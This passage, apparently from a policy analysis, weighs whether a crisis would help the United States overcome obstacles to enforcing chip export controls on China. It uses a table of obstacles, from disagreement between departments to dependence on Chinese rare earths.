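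The other reading is that a state lacks capacity in the ordinary sense if it cannot get its departments to agree or protect its factories from retaliation. Washington did decide on the Affiliates Rule, but gave it up because American factories needed Chinese metals.

The two readings fit different obstacles.

| Obstacle | Would a crisis remove it? |
|---|---|
| Departments disagree | Mostly, if the president takes a side |
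| Companies lobby to keep selling | Partly, as the mood in Congress after the Nvidia scandal suggests |
| No law on AI licensing or audits | Only if Congress acts, and courts may limit what a president does meanwhile |
| Few experienced export officials | Not for a year or more |
| Dependence on Chinese rare earths | No, and a confrontation with China would make it worse |

The optimistic reading is convincing for the first two obstacles. The Megaspeed delay was mainly a failure to decide, since nothing prevented Trump from telling Commerce to list the company. But a late decision can be useless, because it does not bring back chips that leave a warehouse in Malaysia while the departments argue for a year.

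The pessimistic reading is stronger for rare earths, and China's response would depend on the kind of crisis. If an AI accident frightened both governments, China might not want to retaliate. If the crisis were over Taiwan, it would probably cut off the metals just as American factories needed them to replace missiles. The United States could not get a refinery running in time, however much it spent, so it would have to rely on whatever it had stockpiled or built beforehand.
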